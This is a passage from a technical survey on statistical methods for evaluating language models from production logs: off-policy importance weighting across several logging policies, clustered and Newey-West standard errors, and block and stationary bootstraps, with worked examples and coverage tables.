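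A 60-day log has only eight or nine Mondays and no complete season. A company with several years of logs would have complete seasons, but the data would come from a succession of different models. Shimizu and colleagues use one logging policy throughout, so their simulations do not show how well a seasonal pattern would hold after the launch of a new model.

### Logs written by several policies

The methods so far can use a system's own rows. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates the value of one policy, the target, from responses that another policy produced. Its basic tool is *importance weighting*, which multiplies each row's value by the ratio of two probabilities:

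estimate = average of v × p_target(a | x) / p_log(a | x).

Here v is the value of response a to request x. If the target is twice as likely as the logging policy to give a response, each appearance of that response in the log counts twice. The weighted log then has, on average, the target's mix of responses. The method works only if the logging policy could have produced every response the target might give.

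After a launch, the log contains rows from two policies. Suppose a response to some request has probability 0.20 under the old policy, 0.05 under the new one and 0.10 under the target, and each policy wrote half the rows for that request. The response makes up 0.125 of those rows, the average of 0.20 and 0.05. The correct weight is 0.10/0.125, or 0.8, which restores the target's share of 0.10. If a team uses the old policy's probability for every row, the weight is 0.10/0.20, or 0.5, and the response's weighted share is 0.0625 instead of 0.10.

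Weighting each row by the policy that wrote it is also unbiased. The old policy's rows get a weight of 0.5 and the new policy's rows get 2.0, and together they also give 0.10. But identical responses then have weights that differ by a factor of four, which adds noise. Agarwal, Basu and colleagues (2017), in *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers*, proved that using the mixture as the denominator never gives a higher variance than weighting each row by its own policy. The mixture also requires only one of the policies to be able to produce the response. If a safety update made the new policy refuse this request every time, the mixture probability would be 0.10 and the weight 1.0, which is still correct. Weighting by the row's own policy would recover only half of the response's share.

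Even the mixture can make poor use of the data. In a small example from Agarwal and colleagues, the target resembles one logging policy and is nearly the opposite of the other, with one row from each. The variance is 64.27 with own-policy weights and 12.43 with the mixture, but only 4.27 if the dissimilar policy's row is discarded. Weighting each policy according to how noisy its rows are, with about 0.02 for the dissimilar policy and 0.98 for the similar one, lowers the variance slightly more, to 4.19. In their larger tests, these noise-based weights did better than the mixture when the logging policies differed greatly and worse when they were similar.

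*Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation* (Huh and Seo, 2026) resolves this by deriving the lowest-variance weights in a class that includes both methods. The weights depend on a small table of averages that describes how much the logging policies overlap. On benchmark data, the new estimator generally had lower error than the older ones.

All of these weights correct only the response factor, so they are valid only if the other three stay fixed. Huh and Seo mention successive changes to a production policy as one source of such data, but in their model every policy's requests come from the same distribution. If users changed at the launch, the mixture would have to use the shares of rows from before and after the launch for each particular kind of request. If 80% of the rows for the request above came after the launch, the mixture probability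 would be 0.08 and the correct weight would be 1.25. A router that chooses a model by the content of the request creates the same problem every day.

Newer work still assumes a stable environment. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) lets analysts compare policies as data arrive, but it requires each policy's value to stay constant. It notes that this may not hold when populations change or novelty wears off.

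When rows go missing for reasons related to their quality, the estimate needs a further correction. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides the weight of each remaining row by the probability that it would remain. If a safety system blocked four out of five security questions at random, each remaining question would count five times. The correction would not work if the system blocked all of them, as in the earlier example, because there would be no rows left to weight.

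### Why weighting fails on open-ended text

In most of these experiments, an action is a choice from a short list. Jagerman and colleagues, for instance, offered 25 items at a time. A language model's action is an entire response, whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose the logging model gives each token of a 300-token response 2% less probability than the target model does. The whole response is 0.98³⁰⁰, or 0.0023, times as likely under the logging model, so its weight is about 430, and a few such rows can dominate the average.

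Landesberg and Narayan measured the effect with the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted rows that would give the same precision. It was below 1% of the actual number of rows for every target that differed from the logging policy. A clone with the same model and prompt but a different random seed should have reached 100%, because the policies were identical, but it reached only 26%. The probabilities must therefore have been unreliable. The researchers had computed them by running each logged response back through the models, and they suspect that the errors came from differences in how the software splits text into tokens and from randomness in the commercial interface.

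They then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample size above 80% but couldn't add responses missing from the log. The share of correctly ordered pairs rose only from 38% to the near-chance 47% mentioned earlier.

To measure what was lacking, Landesberg and Narayan defined a region of typical responses for each target, which contains 90% of what the target writes. Only 19% to 49% of the logged responses fell in that region for the three targets that were not clones. If a share α of the target's responses and a share β of the logged ones fall in the region, the standard error of any weighted estimate is at least

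σα/√(βn) × √(1 + χ²),

where σ is the smallest spread of outcomes in the region and χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their responses within it. In their benchmark the resulting inflation of the standard error was between 24 and 61 times. With α at 0.9 and β at 0.19, however, the factor α/√β is only about 2.1. Most of the inflation therefore seems to come from the mismatch inside the region, and a log could contain plenty of broadly typical responses and still be of little use. The paper's rule of thumb, which is to avoid weighting when β is below 0.7, should be read as a minimum requirement.

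The paper recommends collecting fresh responses to the same requests instead. Scoring these with the calibrated judge ordered 94% of pairs correctly on average, and adding weighted log data to them gave no improvement. The comparison comes from one benchmark with five configurations, but the argument about long responses applies much more widely. Landesberg and Narayan suggest that weighting may remain usable for short outputs, near-identical policies and choices between tools.

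Advertising logs present a related difficulty when they don't include the probabilities behind the system's choices. *Beyond IPS* (2026) also replays candidate policies on logged requests and scores the results with a model trained to predict rewards, but that model can still learn only from situations the old system produced. A company can also plan for later evaluation before collecting the data. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies how to set action probabilities so that the log supports accurate estimates, and how much reward a company gives up by doing so. For a language model, a practical version would be to randomise which of two models answers a small share of requests. The action is then a choice between two options with known probabilities, so the length of the response no longer matters.

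Fresh responses also have limits in a changing log. The requests still come from the past, so the estimate describes the new model's performance on last month's questions, some of which were reactions to the old model's answers. The calibration function may be inaccurate for the new responses, and Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking it with about 50 to 200 new trusted labels for each model. Later outcomes cannot serve as those labels because no customer saw the fresh responses.

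## Standard errors when log rows depend on one another

The usual standard error, s/√n, omits the covariances between rows, so it is too small when nearby rows tend to score alike. A team can account for these covariances by grouping the rows, for example by user or day, or by using the order in which the rows arrived.

### The long-run variance

In a stationary log, the covariance between two rows depends only on how far apart they are. Write γₖ for the covariance between rows k places apart, so that γ₀ is the variance of a single row. A log of n rows contains n − k pairs at distance k, and each pair counts twice in the variance of the mean. Collecting the pairs by distance gives

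Var(v̄) = (1/n) × [γ₀ + 2 × the sum of (1 − k/n)γₖ for k from 1 to n − 1].

If the covariances fade quickly compared with the length of the log, the factor 1 − k/n is close to one wherever γₖ is large enough to matter. The bracket then approaches the *long-run variance*,

Ω = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …),

and the standard error of the mean is √(Ω/n). For independent rows Ω equals γ₀, which brings back the usual formula.

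A first-order autoregressive series is the standard example. Each value's deviation from the mean is φ times the previous deviation plus fresh noise, so the correlation between rows k apart is φᵏ. Adding these up gives

Ω = γ₀ × (1 + φ)/(1 − φ).

With φ = 0.5, the correlations are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which sum to 1, so Ω is three times γ₀. The standard error is therefore 1.73 times the usual one, and 12,000 rows give the same precision as 4,000 independent ones. With φ = 0.8, Ω is nine times γ₀, as in the earlier log of passes and fails. Negative correlation reduces the standard error, but it is hard to see why a production log would have much of it.

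### Where the dependence comes from

Repeat users are the most obvious source of dependence between rows. One person's requests tend to share a topic, a level of difficulty and a writing style, and requests within a session also share a conversation history. Near-duplicate requests create dependence across users, for instance when many customers send the same template or try the same popular prompt.

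Bakshy and Eckles (2013), in *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, describe both effects at Facebook. They give the example of an advertising experiment with a million ad impressions but only 1,000 distinct ads and 10,000 distinct users. Their model treats each observation as an overall mean plus a deviation for the user, a deviation for the item and leftover noise. In this model the variance of an average over N rows is

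(1/N) × (ν_A σ²_user + ν_B σ²_item + σ²_noise),

where ν_A is the average number of rows that share a row's user, counting the row itself, and ν_B is the same for items. If the million impressions are spread evenly, ν_A is 100 and ν_B is 1,000. Suppose that users and ads each account for just 1% of the variance. The variance of the average is then 0.01 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.98, or about 12, times what the usual formula gives, so the million rows are worth about 83,000. In a production log, a request template would take the place of the ad.

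Incidents can affect unrelated users at the same time. When Anthropic first ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for AI agents, as many as 6% of tasks failed because of errors in the containers that ran them, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. In a live log, failures like these would probably come in bursts and cause runs of low scores that last hours.

A daily cycle can make rows from the same hour resemble one another, for example when programmers send hard questions during office hours and other people send easier ones at night. If the cycle is perfectly regular, it adds no uncertainty to an average over whole days, because every day contains the same peaks and troughs. The cycle matters if the window cuts through a day, or if the size of the cycle varies from one day to the next.

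### Cluster-robust standard errors and the design effect

The cluster-robust formula needs a label that assigns each row to a group, or *cluster*, such as a user or a day. It has four steps:

1. Subtract the overall mean from every row.
2. Add up these deviations within each group.
3. Square each group's sum and add the squares.
4. Divide by n² and take the square root.

Suppose three users send two requests each. The first user's responses score 0.9 and 0.8, the second's 0.5 and 0.6, and the third's 0.7 and 0.7. The mean is 0.7, and the users' summed deviations from it are +0.3, −0.3 and 0. The squares of these sums add up to 0.18. Dividing by 36, the square of the number of requests, gives a variance of 0.005 and a standard error of 0.071. The usual formula, which treats the six scores as independent, gives 0.058.

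The clustered standard error sums the deviations from the mean within each group and squares the total, which also multiplies the deviations together: (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. The term 2ab estimates the covariance that the usual formula leaves out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the formula as the usual variance plus these cross-products. The usual standard error is correct if the cross-products add up to zero. A group whose rows are all perfectly correlated counts as a single observation.

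The key assumption is that the groups are uncorrelated with one another (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022, *Cluster-Robust Inference*). Rows within a group can be correlated in any pattern, and their variances can differ. The basic formula tends to underestimate the variance when there are few groups, so the most widely used version multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1) for a simple mean, where G is the number of groups. With only three users, the correction is large and raises the standard error in the example to 0.087. Another version, the jackknife, recomputes the mean leaving out one group at a time. Simulations suggest that it usually gives the most reliable tests, though they can be too cautious.

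If every group has m rows and every pair of rows in a group has the same correlation ρ, the variance is the usual one multiplied by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Each row shares its group with m − 1 other rows, and each of those adds ρ. Survey statisticians associate this expression with Leslie Kish, and economists call it the Moulton factor.

Without the launch, mean quality in the running example stays constant for 60 days of 200 rows each. If two rows from the same day have a correlation of 0.02, which would be almost invisible in a plot, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.02 = 4.98. The standard error rises from 0.0018 to 0.0041, and the 12,000 rows give about the same precision as 2,400 independent rows.

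Scoring more rows per day would hardly reduce the standard error. With 2,000 rows a day instead of 200, the design effect would be about 41 and the standard error 0.0037. Over 60 days, the standard error could never fall below 0.0036, because the days differ from one another. Only logging for longer would reduce that part of the error. The same correlation affects sparse trusted labels less. If reviewers label ten rows a day, the design effect for an average of those labels is only 1.18.

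Whether 0.0041 is the right standard error also depends on what the team wants to estimate. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites the principle that the need for clustering depends on how researchers sampled the data as well as on correlation within groups. If each day's 200 rows are a random sample of that day's traffic and the team wants the average over those 60 days, the standard error is about 0.0018, because differences between days are part of the quantity it is estimating. The 0.0041 figure applies to the system's long-run quality, since the 60 days are then a sample too.

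### What clustering changes on benchmarks

Most evidence on the size of the correction for language models comes from benchmarks, where several questions often share a passage of text. Miller computed both standard errors, in points out of 100, for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM consists of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

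| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

If all groups in a benchmark were the same size, the design effect would imply within-group correlations of about 0.54 for DROP, 0.28 for MGSM and 0.09 for RACE-H. These are far higher than one would expect between two unrelated users on the same day. But a day of traffic contains many more rows than a passage has questions, so a much weaker correlation can inflate the standard error as much.

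Later work has mostly extended Miller's formulas or made them easier to use. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that implements them. In its reanalysis of a public model comparison, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) fits a single statistical model with a random deviation for each question and, where needed, each cluster. It reproduces Miller's results for two language models and extends to more. Unlike the cluster-robust formula, this approach assumes a particular form of dependence.

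A row can also belong to two overlapping groups. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) collected answers to 116 survey questions for up to 2,700 invented biographies, so each answer shared a question with some rows and a biography with others. With standard errors clustered by both question and biography, the large effects remained statistically significant, but several small effects of race and age did not. In a production log, the two groups would typically be users and days. The two-way variance is the variance clustered by user, plus the variance clustered by day, minus the variance clustered by each combination of user and day, which the first two terms both include.

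Grouping by item as well as by user is not always necessary. In Bakshy and Eckles's tests on Facebook data, accounting only for dependence within users often gave reasonable error rates when the treatment had no effect at all. When a treatment helped some items and harmed others, the analysis sometimes had to account for dependence within items too.

### When groups are not enough

Clustering standard errors by user is enough if users are independent of one another and none dominates the log. Clustering by day also accounts for incidents that affect many users at once, if their effects end by midnight.

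A log may have too few groups for reliable clustered standard errors. *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has an actual rate of 8% to 12%. A 60-day log clustered by day is just above the minimum, but a two-week log is well below it.

Clustered standard errors can be unreliable when the sample is small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions in groups of varying difficulty. Confidence intervals based on clustered standard errors contained the true value less often than they should have. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every size. That model had an advantage because the data were generated from its own assumptions, but in further tests with mismatched assumptions, Bayesian intervals generally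 did no worse than the standard ones. Even when a log has thousands of scored rows, its set of trusted labels may be small enough to have this problem.

Heavy users are likely to create very large groups, which are a separate problem. When groups are unequal, the correct m is the ν_A of Bakshy and Eckles, which can be much larger than the average group size. Suppose a log has 200 rows from 100 users, one of whom sent 101 requests and the others one each. Then ν_A is 51.5, and a correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of about 6. Using the average of two requests per user would give only 1.1. The cluster-robust formula does not assume equal groups, but its estimate would be very noisy here because it would depend mostly on the heavy user's squared sum.

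*Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) derives the exact condition under which conventional methods are consistent, meaning that their error shrinks toward zero as the data grow. Large groups can violate this condition, and the paper found that 77% of empirical articles in two leading economics journals in 2020–2021 did not meet it. One of its remedies recomputes the uncertainty from subsamples. The other gives less weight to rows from large groups, which changes the estimate and may not suit a team that wants every response to count equally.

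Clustering still fails when the groups depend on one another. If Monday's outage continues into Tuesday, or a news story changes the requests for a week, clustering by day omits the covariance between days. If the daily means in the running example follow an autoregressive series with φ = 0.5, the correct standard error is about 0.0070, but clustering by day still gives about 0.0041. Clustering by week would capture most of the dependence but leave only eight or nine groups.

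### The Newey–West estimator

A formula that uses time order avoids having to draw a boundary between groups. The best-known one comes from Newey and West (1986), in *A Simple, Positive Semi-Definite, Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Consistent Covariance Matrix*. Heteroskedasticity means that the variance differs between observations, and autocorrelation is another name for serial dependence. For a mean, the method estimates Ω directly:

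1. Put the observations in time order and subtract their mean, which leaves deviations u₁, …, uₙ.
2. For each distance, or *lag*, k, estimate the covariance as γ̂ₖ = (1/n) × the sum of uₜuₜ₊ₖ.
3. Choose a largest lag L, called the bandwidth, and give lag k the weight 1 − k/(L + 1).
4. Compute Ω̂ = γ̂₀ + 2 × the sum of the weighted γ̂ₖ for k from 1 to L.
5. Take √(Ω̂/n) as the standard error.

Including every lag at full weight would always give an estimate of exactly zero, because the sum over all lags equals the square of the summed deviations, divided by n, and deviations from a mean add up to zero. Stopping at L with full weights avoids this but can produce a negative variance estimate. With L = 1, for example, the estimate would be γ̂₀ + 2γ̂₁, which is negative if the lag-1 correlation is below −0.5. The declining weights, known as the Bartlett kernel, make the estimate γ̂₀ + γ̂₁, which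 cannot be negative. "Positive semi-definite" in the paper's title refers to this guarantee.

The weights also shrink the covariances that the estimate should include. In an autoregressive series with φ = 0.5, the true Ω is 3γ₀. With four lags, the estimate averages about 2.2γ₀ in a long series, so the standard error is 14% too small. With 20 lags, the standard error is only 3% too small, but the estimate is noisier. *Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Consistent Covariance Matrix Estimation* (Andrews, 1991) derives the weights and bandwidths that minimise the error in large samples and shows how to choose the bandwidth from the data.

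By default, the R function *NeweyWest* selects the bandwidth automatically and prewhitens the data: it first removes some of the dependence with a simple autoregression, then adjusts the result afterwards. Users have to switch prewhitening off to get the original estimator. Two teams could therefore report different "Newey–West" standard errors for the same log, so it is worth recording the bandwidth and whether the software prewhitened the data.

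For a production log, the unit of time matters even more. In the running example with a within-day correlation of 0.02, each row is weakly correlated with the 199 other rows from the same day. Applying the method to individual rows with 20 lags would give a standard error of about 0.0021, roughly half the correct 0.0041, because most of those other rows are more than 20 rows away. It is better to average each day first and apply the method to the 60 daily means. With no lags, this gives 0.0041, the same as clustering by day. If the daily means also depend on one another with φ = 0.5, using four lags would give a little under 0.006 on average, which is closer to the correct 0.0070 but still too small, because 60 days contain little information about dependence that lasts several days.

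Both approaches assume that the mean stays constant, so a launch inside the window would distort them. They also leave out the error in the calibration function. In Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, 95% intervals that used cluster-robust standard errors but treated the calibration function as fixed contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. Refitting the calibration function in every bootstrap resample, along with the residual correction, raised coverage to at least 93%.

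## Block and stationary bootstraps

The Newey–West formula gives a standard error for a plain average of scores, but not for an estimate that relies on a fitted calibration function. For such an estimate, the analyst can use a *bootstrap*. The analyst builds many imitation logs from the real one, repeats the whole calculation on each, and uses the standard deviation of the results as the standard error.

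Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap in 1979 for independent data. Each imitation log, or *resample*, consists of n rows drawn at random with replacement from the n real rows, so some rows appear several times and others not at all.

Resampling single rows fails when the rows are dependent, as Kesar Singh pointed out in 1981. Each row is drawn independently, so the resample loses the correlation between neighbouring rows in the log. For a plain average, the bootstrap then reproduces the usual standard error, s/√n, which assumes independent rows.

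Suppose a log contains ten calibrated values in this order:

0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9.

Their mean is 0.70, and the correlation between neighbours is 0.59. Resampling rows one at a time gives a standard error of 0.057, which does not account for that correlation. Block bootstraps preserve some of the correlation by resampling runs of consecutive rows.

### Moving and circular blocks

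Künsch (1989) and Liu and Singh (1992) developed the *moving block bootstrap*, which has five steps:

1. Choose a block length ℓ.
2. List every run of ℓ consecutive rows. A log of n rows has n − ℓ + 1 of them, and they overlap.
3. Draw runs at random, with replacement, and join them end to end until there are at least n rows. Cut off any surplus.
4. Calculate the estimate from the resample.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, usually 1,000 times or more, and take the standard deviation of the estimates.

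With ℓ = 3, the ten values contain eight blocks. If the random draws pick the blocks that start at rows 4, 6, 1 and 5, the resample is:

| Block starts at | Rows used | Values |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4, 5, 6 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 |
| 6 | 6, 7, 8 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 (6 and 7 are surplus) | 0.5 |

The resample's mean is 0.62. Low values appear together, as they did in the log, so the means of block resamples vary more than those of single-row resamples.

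Among pairs of rows k places apart in the resample, a share of about 1 − k/ℓ come from the same block and keep their original covariance. In the other pairs, the two rows come from separately drawn blocks and are independent. The bootstrap therefore weights the covariance at distance k by 1 − k/ℓ. These are the Newey–West weights with L = ℓ − 1, so the two methods give nearly the same standard error for a plain average. The bootstrap is worth the extra computation when the estimate is more complicated than an average.

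Moving blocks underweight rows near the ends of the log. In the example, row 1 belongs to only one of the eight blocks, while row 5 belongs to three. Because the values near both ends are high, the resample means centre on 0.66 instead of 0.70. *Time-series Bootstraps*, a documentation page for the Python library arch, advises against the moving block version for this reason.

The *circular block bootstrap* solves the problem by joining the last row to the first, so that a block starting at row 10 continues at row 1. Every row can then start a block, so all rows are equally likely to appear. With circular blocks of two rows, the standard error for the ten values is 0.074, 31% larger than the single-row figure.

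### The stationary bootstrap

Politis and Romano proposed a version with random block lengths in *The stationary bootstrap* (1994). The log wraps around as before, and ℓ is now the expected block length. Estima, a maker of statistics software, explains in its manual that at each row the procedure starts a new block with probability 1/ℓ and otherwise takes the next row. Block lengths therefore follow a geometric distribution, and a block has length j with probability (1/ℓ)(1 − 1/ℓ)^(j−1).

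With an expected length of three, one resample of the ten values might be:

| Block starts at | Length drawn | Rows used | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 9, 10, 1, 2 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2 | 3, 4 | 0.9, 0.7 |
| 6 | 5 | 6, 7, 8 (9 and 10 are surplus) | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 |

The mean is 0.74. For a plain average, we don't need to draw resamples, because an exact formula gives the variance over all possible resamples. For these ten values, the formula gives a standard error of 0.071.

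The resampled series is stationary, unlike one built from fixed-length blocks. In the moving block example, positions 1 and 2 of every resample come from the same block but positions 3 and 4 come from different blocks, so the correlation between neighbours depends on their position. With geometric lengths, the chance of starting a new block is 1/ℓ at every position, no matter how long the current block has lasted. Wrapping gives every row a successor and makes each position equally likely to hold any row. A stretch of the resample therefore has the same joint distribution wherever it begins.

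"Stationary" in "stationary bootstrap" refers only to the resampled series. The log must also be stationary for the standard error to be valid.

### How accurate the versions are

All of these bootstraps estimate the long-run variance Ω, and with few blocks the estimate can be far off. Lahiri (1999) compared four of them: moving, circular, stationary, and an older version that cuts the log into non-overlapping blocks. All four had the same bias in large samples, but the stationary bootstrap appeared to have more than twice the variance of the non-overlapping version. This seemed plausible because random block lengths add another source of variation.

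The result was wrong. Nordman (2009), in *A note on the stationary bootstrap's variance*, traced it to what seems to be a missing minus sign in Lahiri's proof and showed that the two versions have the same variance in large samples. In simulations of three autoregressive series, the ratio of the variances approached one as the series grew longer. The corrected variances of the estimate of Ω are approximately

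- (4/3) × Ω²ℓ/n for moving and circular blocks;
- 2 × Ω²ℓ/n for non-overlapping blocks and the stationary bootstrap.

Overlapping blocks of fixed length are therefore somewhat more accurate. When each method uses its own best block length, the circular bootstrap's mean squared error is 24% lower than the stationary bootstrap's. A poor block length can easily increase the error by more than this difference.

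### Choosing the block length

Short blocks cut off dependence that lasts longer than the block, so they usually make the standard error too small. Long blocks keep more of the dependence, but the log then contains few of them and the estimate becomes noisy. The bias of the estimate of Ω is about −G/ℓ, where

G = 2(γ₁ + 2γ₂ + 3γ₃ + …).

G gives extra weight to distant rows, because short blocks lose most of their covariance. For the stationary bootstrap, the mean squared error is then approximately

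G²/ℓ² + 2Ω²ℓ/n.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best expected length:

ℓ = (G/Ω)^(2/3) × n^(1/3).

The best block length for the circular bootstrap is about 14% longer than the best mean block length for the stationary bootstrap. Each is the cube root of the number of records in the log multiplied by a constant, which can be large. For the stationary bootstrap on a first-order autoregressive series, the constant is 1.2 when neighbours have a correlation of 0.5 and 4.5 when they have a correlation of 0.9.

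Ignoring the constant makes the blocks far too short in the running example, which has 60 days of 200 rows. The cube root of 12,000 is about 23, so a team that used it as the block length would resample runs of 23 rows, or less than three hours of traffic. With no launch and the earlier within-day correlation of 0.02, blocks this short miss most of the dependence, as the row-level Newey–West estimate did, and give a standard error of about 0.0022 instead of 0.0041. With the true covariances, the formula gives an expected block length of about 325 rows, or a little over a day and a half.

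In practice, a team has to estimate G and Ω from the same log. The best-known rule, from Politis and White (2004), finds the distance beyond which the sample correlations are negligible, estimates G and Ω from the correlations up to roughly that distance, and puts these estimates into the formula. In a log of 12,000 rows, the rule treats correlations below about 0.037 as negligible, so it would probably leave out the day-level correlation of 0.02 and give very short blocks, even though that correlation more than doubles the standard error.

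Politis and White had also relied on Lahiri's variance for the stationary bootstrap. That variance was more than twice the correct value, so the original rule gave an expected block length that was more than a fifth too short. According to Nordman, the corrected length is (2/3)^(1/3), or 0.87, times the rule's length for circular blocks. Patton, Politis and White published a correction in 2009, so it is worth checking whether software for the stationary bootstrap includes it. The Python library *tsbootstrap* (Gilda, 2026) uses the corrected rule by default.

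Resampling whole days is safer because it preserves all the dependence within each day and the mix of daytime and night-time requests. With only 60 daily observations, a block length equal to the cube root of the sample size is about four days (3.9), which gives 15 blocks.

Suppose the daily means follow an autoregressive series with φ = 0.5, so the correct standard error is 0.0070. The best expected block length for the stationary bootstrap is then 4.7 days. But typically only the correlation between consecutive days would be large enough to count under the Politis–White rule. If the sample value of that correlation equalled its true value, the rule would give 2.5 days.

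Landesberg and Narayan suggest choosing the block length with "a simple variance-stability sweep", but they do not describe it further. This may mean calculating the standard error for various block lengths and looking for a range where it hardly changes. The table shows what circular blocks would give on average in the example with dependent days.

| Block length | Number of blocks | Typical standard error |
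|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 60 | 0.0040 |
| 2 days | 30 | 0.0048 |
| 4 days | 15 | 0.0055 |
| 6 days | 10 | 0.0058 |
| 10 days | 6 | 0.0059 |
| 15 days | 4 | 0.0057 |
| 30 days | 2 | 0.0047 |

The bootstrap standard error levels off at about 0.0058 for blocks of six to fifteen days, 17% below the correct value of 0.0070, which it never reaches at any block length. The bootstrap measures how much the block means differ from the mean of the whole log, and a long block makes up so much of the log that its mean cannot differ greatly from the overall mean. With four-day blocks, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value about 88% of the time, even if the standard error always equalled its typical value. In a single log, the standard error would also vary by about 15% in either direction, which might hide the plateau completely.

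Estimated block lengths approach the best one slowly as the series length n grows. In *Convergence rates of empirical block length selectors for block bootstrap* (2014), the relative error of a popular rule that tunes the length on shorter stretches of the series shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much data. Existing rules can do no better than n^(−1/3), which would still require eight times as much.

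*Stationary Bootstrap* (2021), a paper on simulation data, recommends checking that the estimated best block length grows as the cube root of the sample size n. For a production log, a team could estimate the length from half the log and then from all of it. The second estimate should be about 26% larger. If it is twice as large, the dependence probably lasts too long to measure from that log.

### Refitting the calibration function in every resample

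A bootstrap simulates the team collecting its log again. A new log would contain new labels as well as new requests, and the team would fit a new calibration function to them, so the analyst has to refit the function in every resample.

The eight-row log from the first section shows how large this error can be. Its four labelled rows had judge scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and labels of 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, and the average calibrated value was 0.625. Suppose a resample of the labelled rows contains rows 1 and 2 once each and row 3 twice, but not row 4. Isotonic regression now gives 0.4 at a judge score of 0.6 and 0.533 at every higher score, because the only label of 0.8 is missing. The new function gives an average of 0.517 over the same eight judge scores. This change of 0.108 is twice the usual standard error of 0.054, but a bootstrap that kept the original function would not capture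 it.

Landesberg and Narayan use the following procedure:

1. Decide on the form of the calibration function, for example whether it includes response length, and keep that form throughout.
2. Draw prompts at random with replacement, and take all the rows that belong to each prompt.
3. Draw again if the resample contains fewer than 30 labelled rows.
4. Refit the calibration function to the labelled rows in the resample.
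5. Calculate the average calibrated value and add the average residual, predicting each label with a function fitted without that row's prompt.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are 2,000 estimates, and use their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the 95% interval.

They compared this procedure with two methods that need less computation. The cluster-robust standard error treats the calibration function as exact. The jackknife adds their leave-one-group-out estimate of the calibration variance, but not the residual correction. The table shows the percentage of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true value.

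| Prompts | Share labelled | Cluster-robust | Jackknife | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5% | 21 | 85 | 93 |
| 250 | 25% | 43 | 86 | 97 |
| 500 | 5% | 28 | 89 | 97 |
| 500 | 25% | 40 | 84 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 21 | 75 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 25% | 35 | 83 | 95 |
| 2,500 | 5% | 15 | 70 | 97 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 52 | 85 | 99 |

Coverage was 70% to 89% for the jackknife and about 95% or a little more for the bootstrap, compared with the 15% to 52% already mentioned for cluster-robust errors. Using 500 resamples instead of 2,000 changed the bootstrap's coverage by at most two percentage points. With 5% of prompts labelled, collecting more prompts did not help the jackknife or cluster-robust errors, and both had their lowest coverage with 2,500 prompts.

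Another comparison divided each estimate's error by its reported standard error, which should give values with a standard deviation of one. With 5% of prompts labelled, the standard deviation was 9.0 for the cluster-robust method, 3.1 for the jackknife and 0.98 for the bootstrap. Landesberg and Narayan note that the jackknife measures variance but leaves bias uncorrected. Bias cannot fully explain the jackknife's 3.1, however, because its average error was only about half a standard error, so its standard errors must also often have been much too small.

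The experiment changed the resampling method and the bias correction together, so it does not show how much each contributed. It also provides little evidence about time dependence, because the bootstrap resampled prompts, not stretches of time, from a benchmark without a meaningful time order. An interval built this way on a production log would omit the covariance between prompts, as would one from the single-row bootstrap.

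A natural adaptation is to draw blocks of consecutive days in step 2 and keep the other steps. Each day's judge scores and labels are drawn together, so the resample preserves dependence in both. No published coverage experiment seems to have tested this combination on judge-scored logs, and it raises some practical problems.

Reviewers need to label rows from across the whole window. If they labelled rows from only four consecutive days, about 16% of resamples made of 15 circular four-day blocks would contain no labels. Those resamples could be redrawn, but the bootstrap still could not measure how labels from other weeks might have differed.

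Copies of a labelled row also need to stay together when the analyst splits the resample for the residual correction. If one copy helps fit the function that predicts another, the residual will be too small. When traffic differs between days and the target is an average over rows, the analyst should divide the total of the resampled values by the number of resampled rows instead of averaging the daily means.

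### Coverage with few blocks

Simulations confirm that block bootstraps give intervals that are too narrow when the log is short compared with the range of its dependence. Gilda simulated 5,000 series of each of several types and calculated a nominal 90% interval for each series' mean, using 999 resamples and automatic block lengths. The table gives the percentage of intervals that contained the true mean.

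| Type of series | Length | Single rows | Moving blocks | Stationary bootstrap | Sieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent values | 200 | 89.6 | 89.0 | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| Autoregressive, φ = 0.9 | 200 | 27.8 | 69.7 | 70.2 | 83.1 |
| Autoregressive, φ = 0.5, with changing variance | 500 | 65.1 | 85.2 | 84.8 | 89.1 |
| Long memory | 1,000 | 8.2 | 27.1 | 28.9 | 21.9 |

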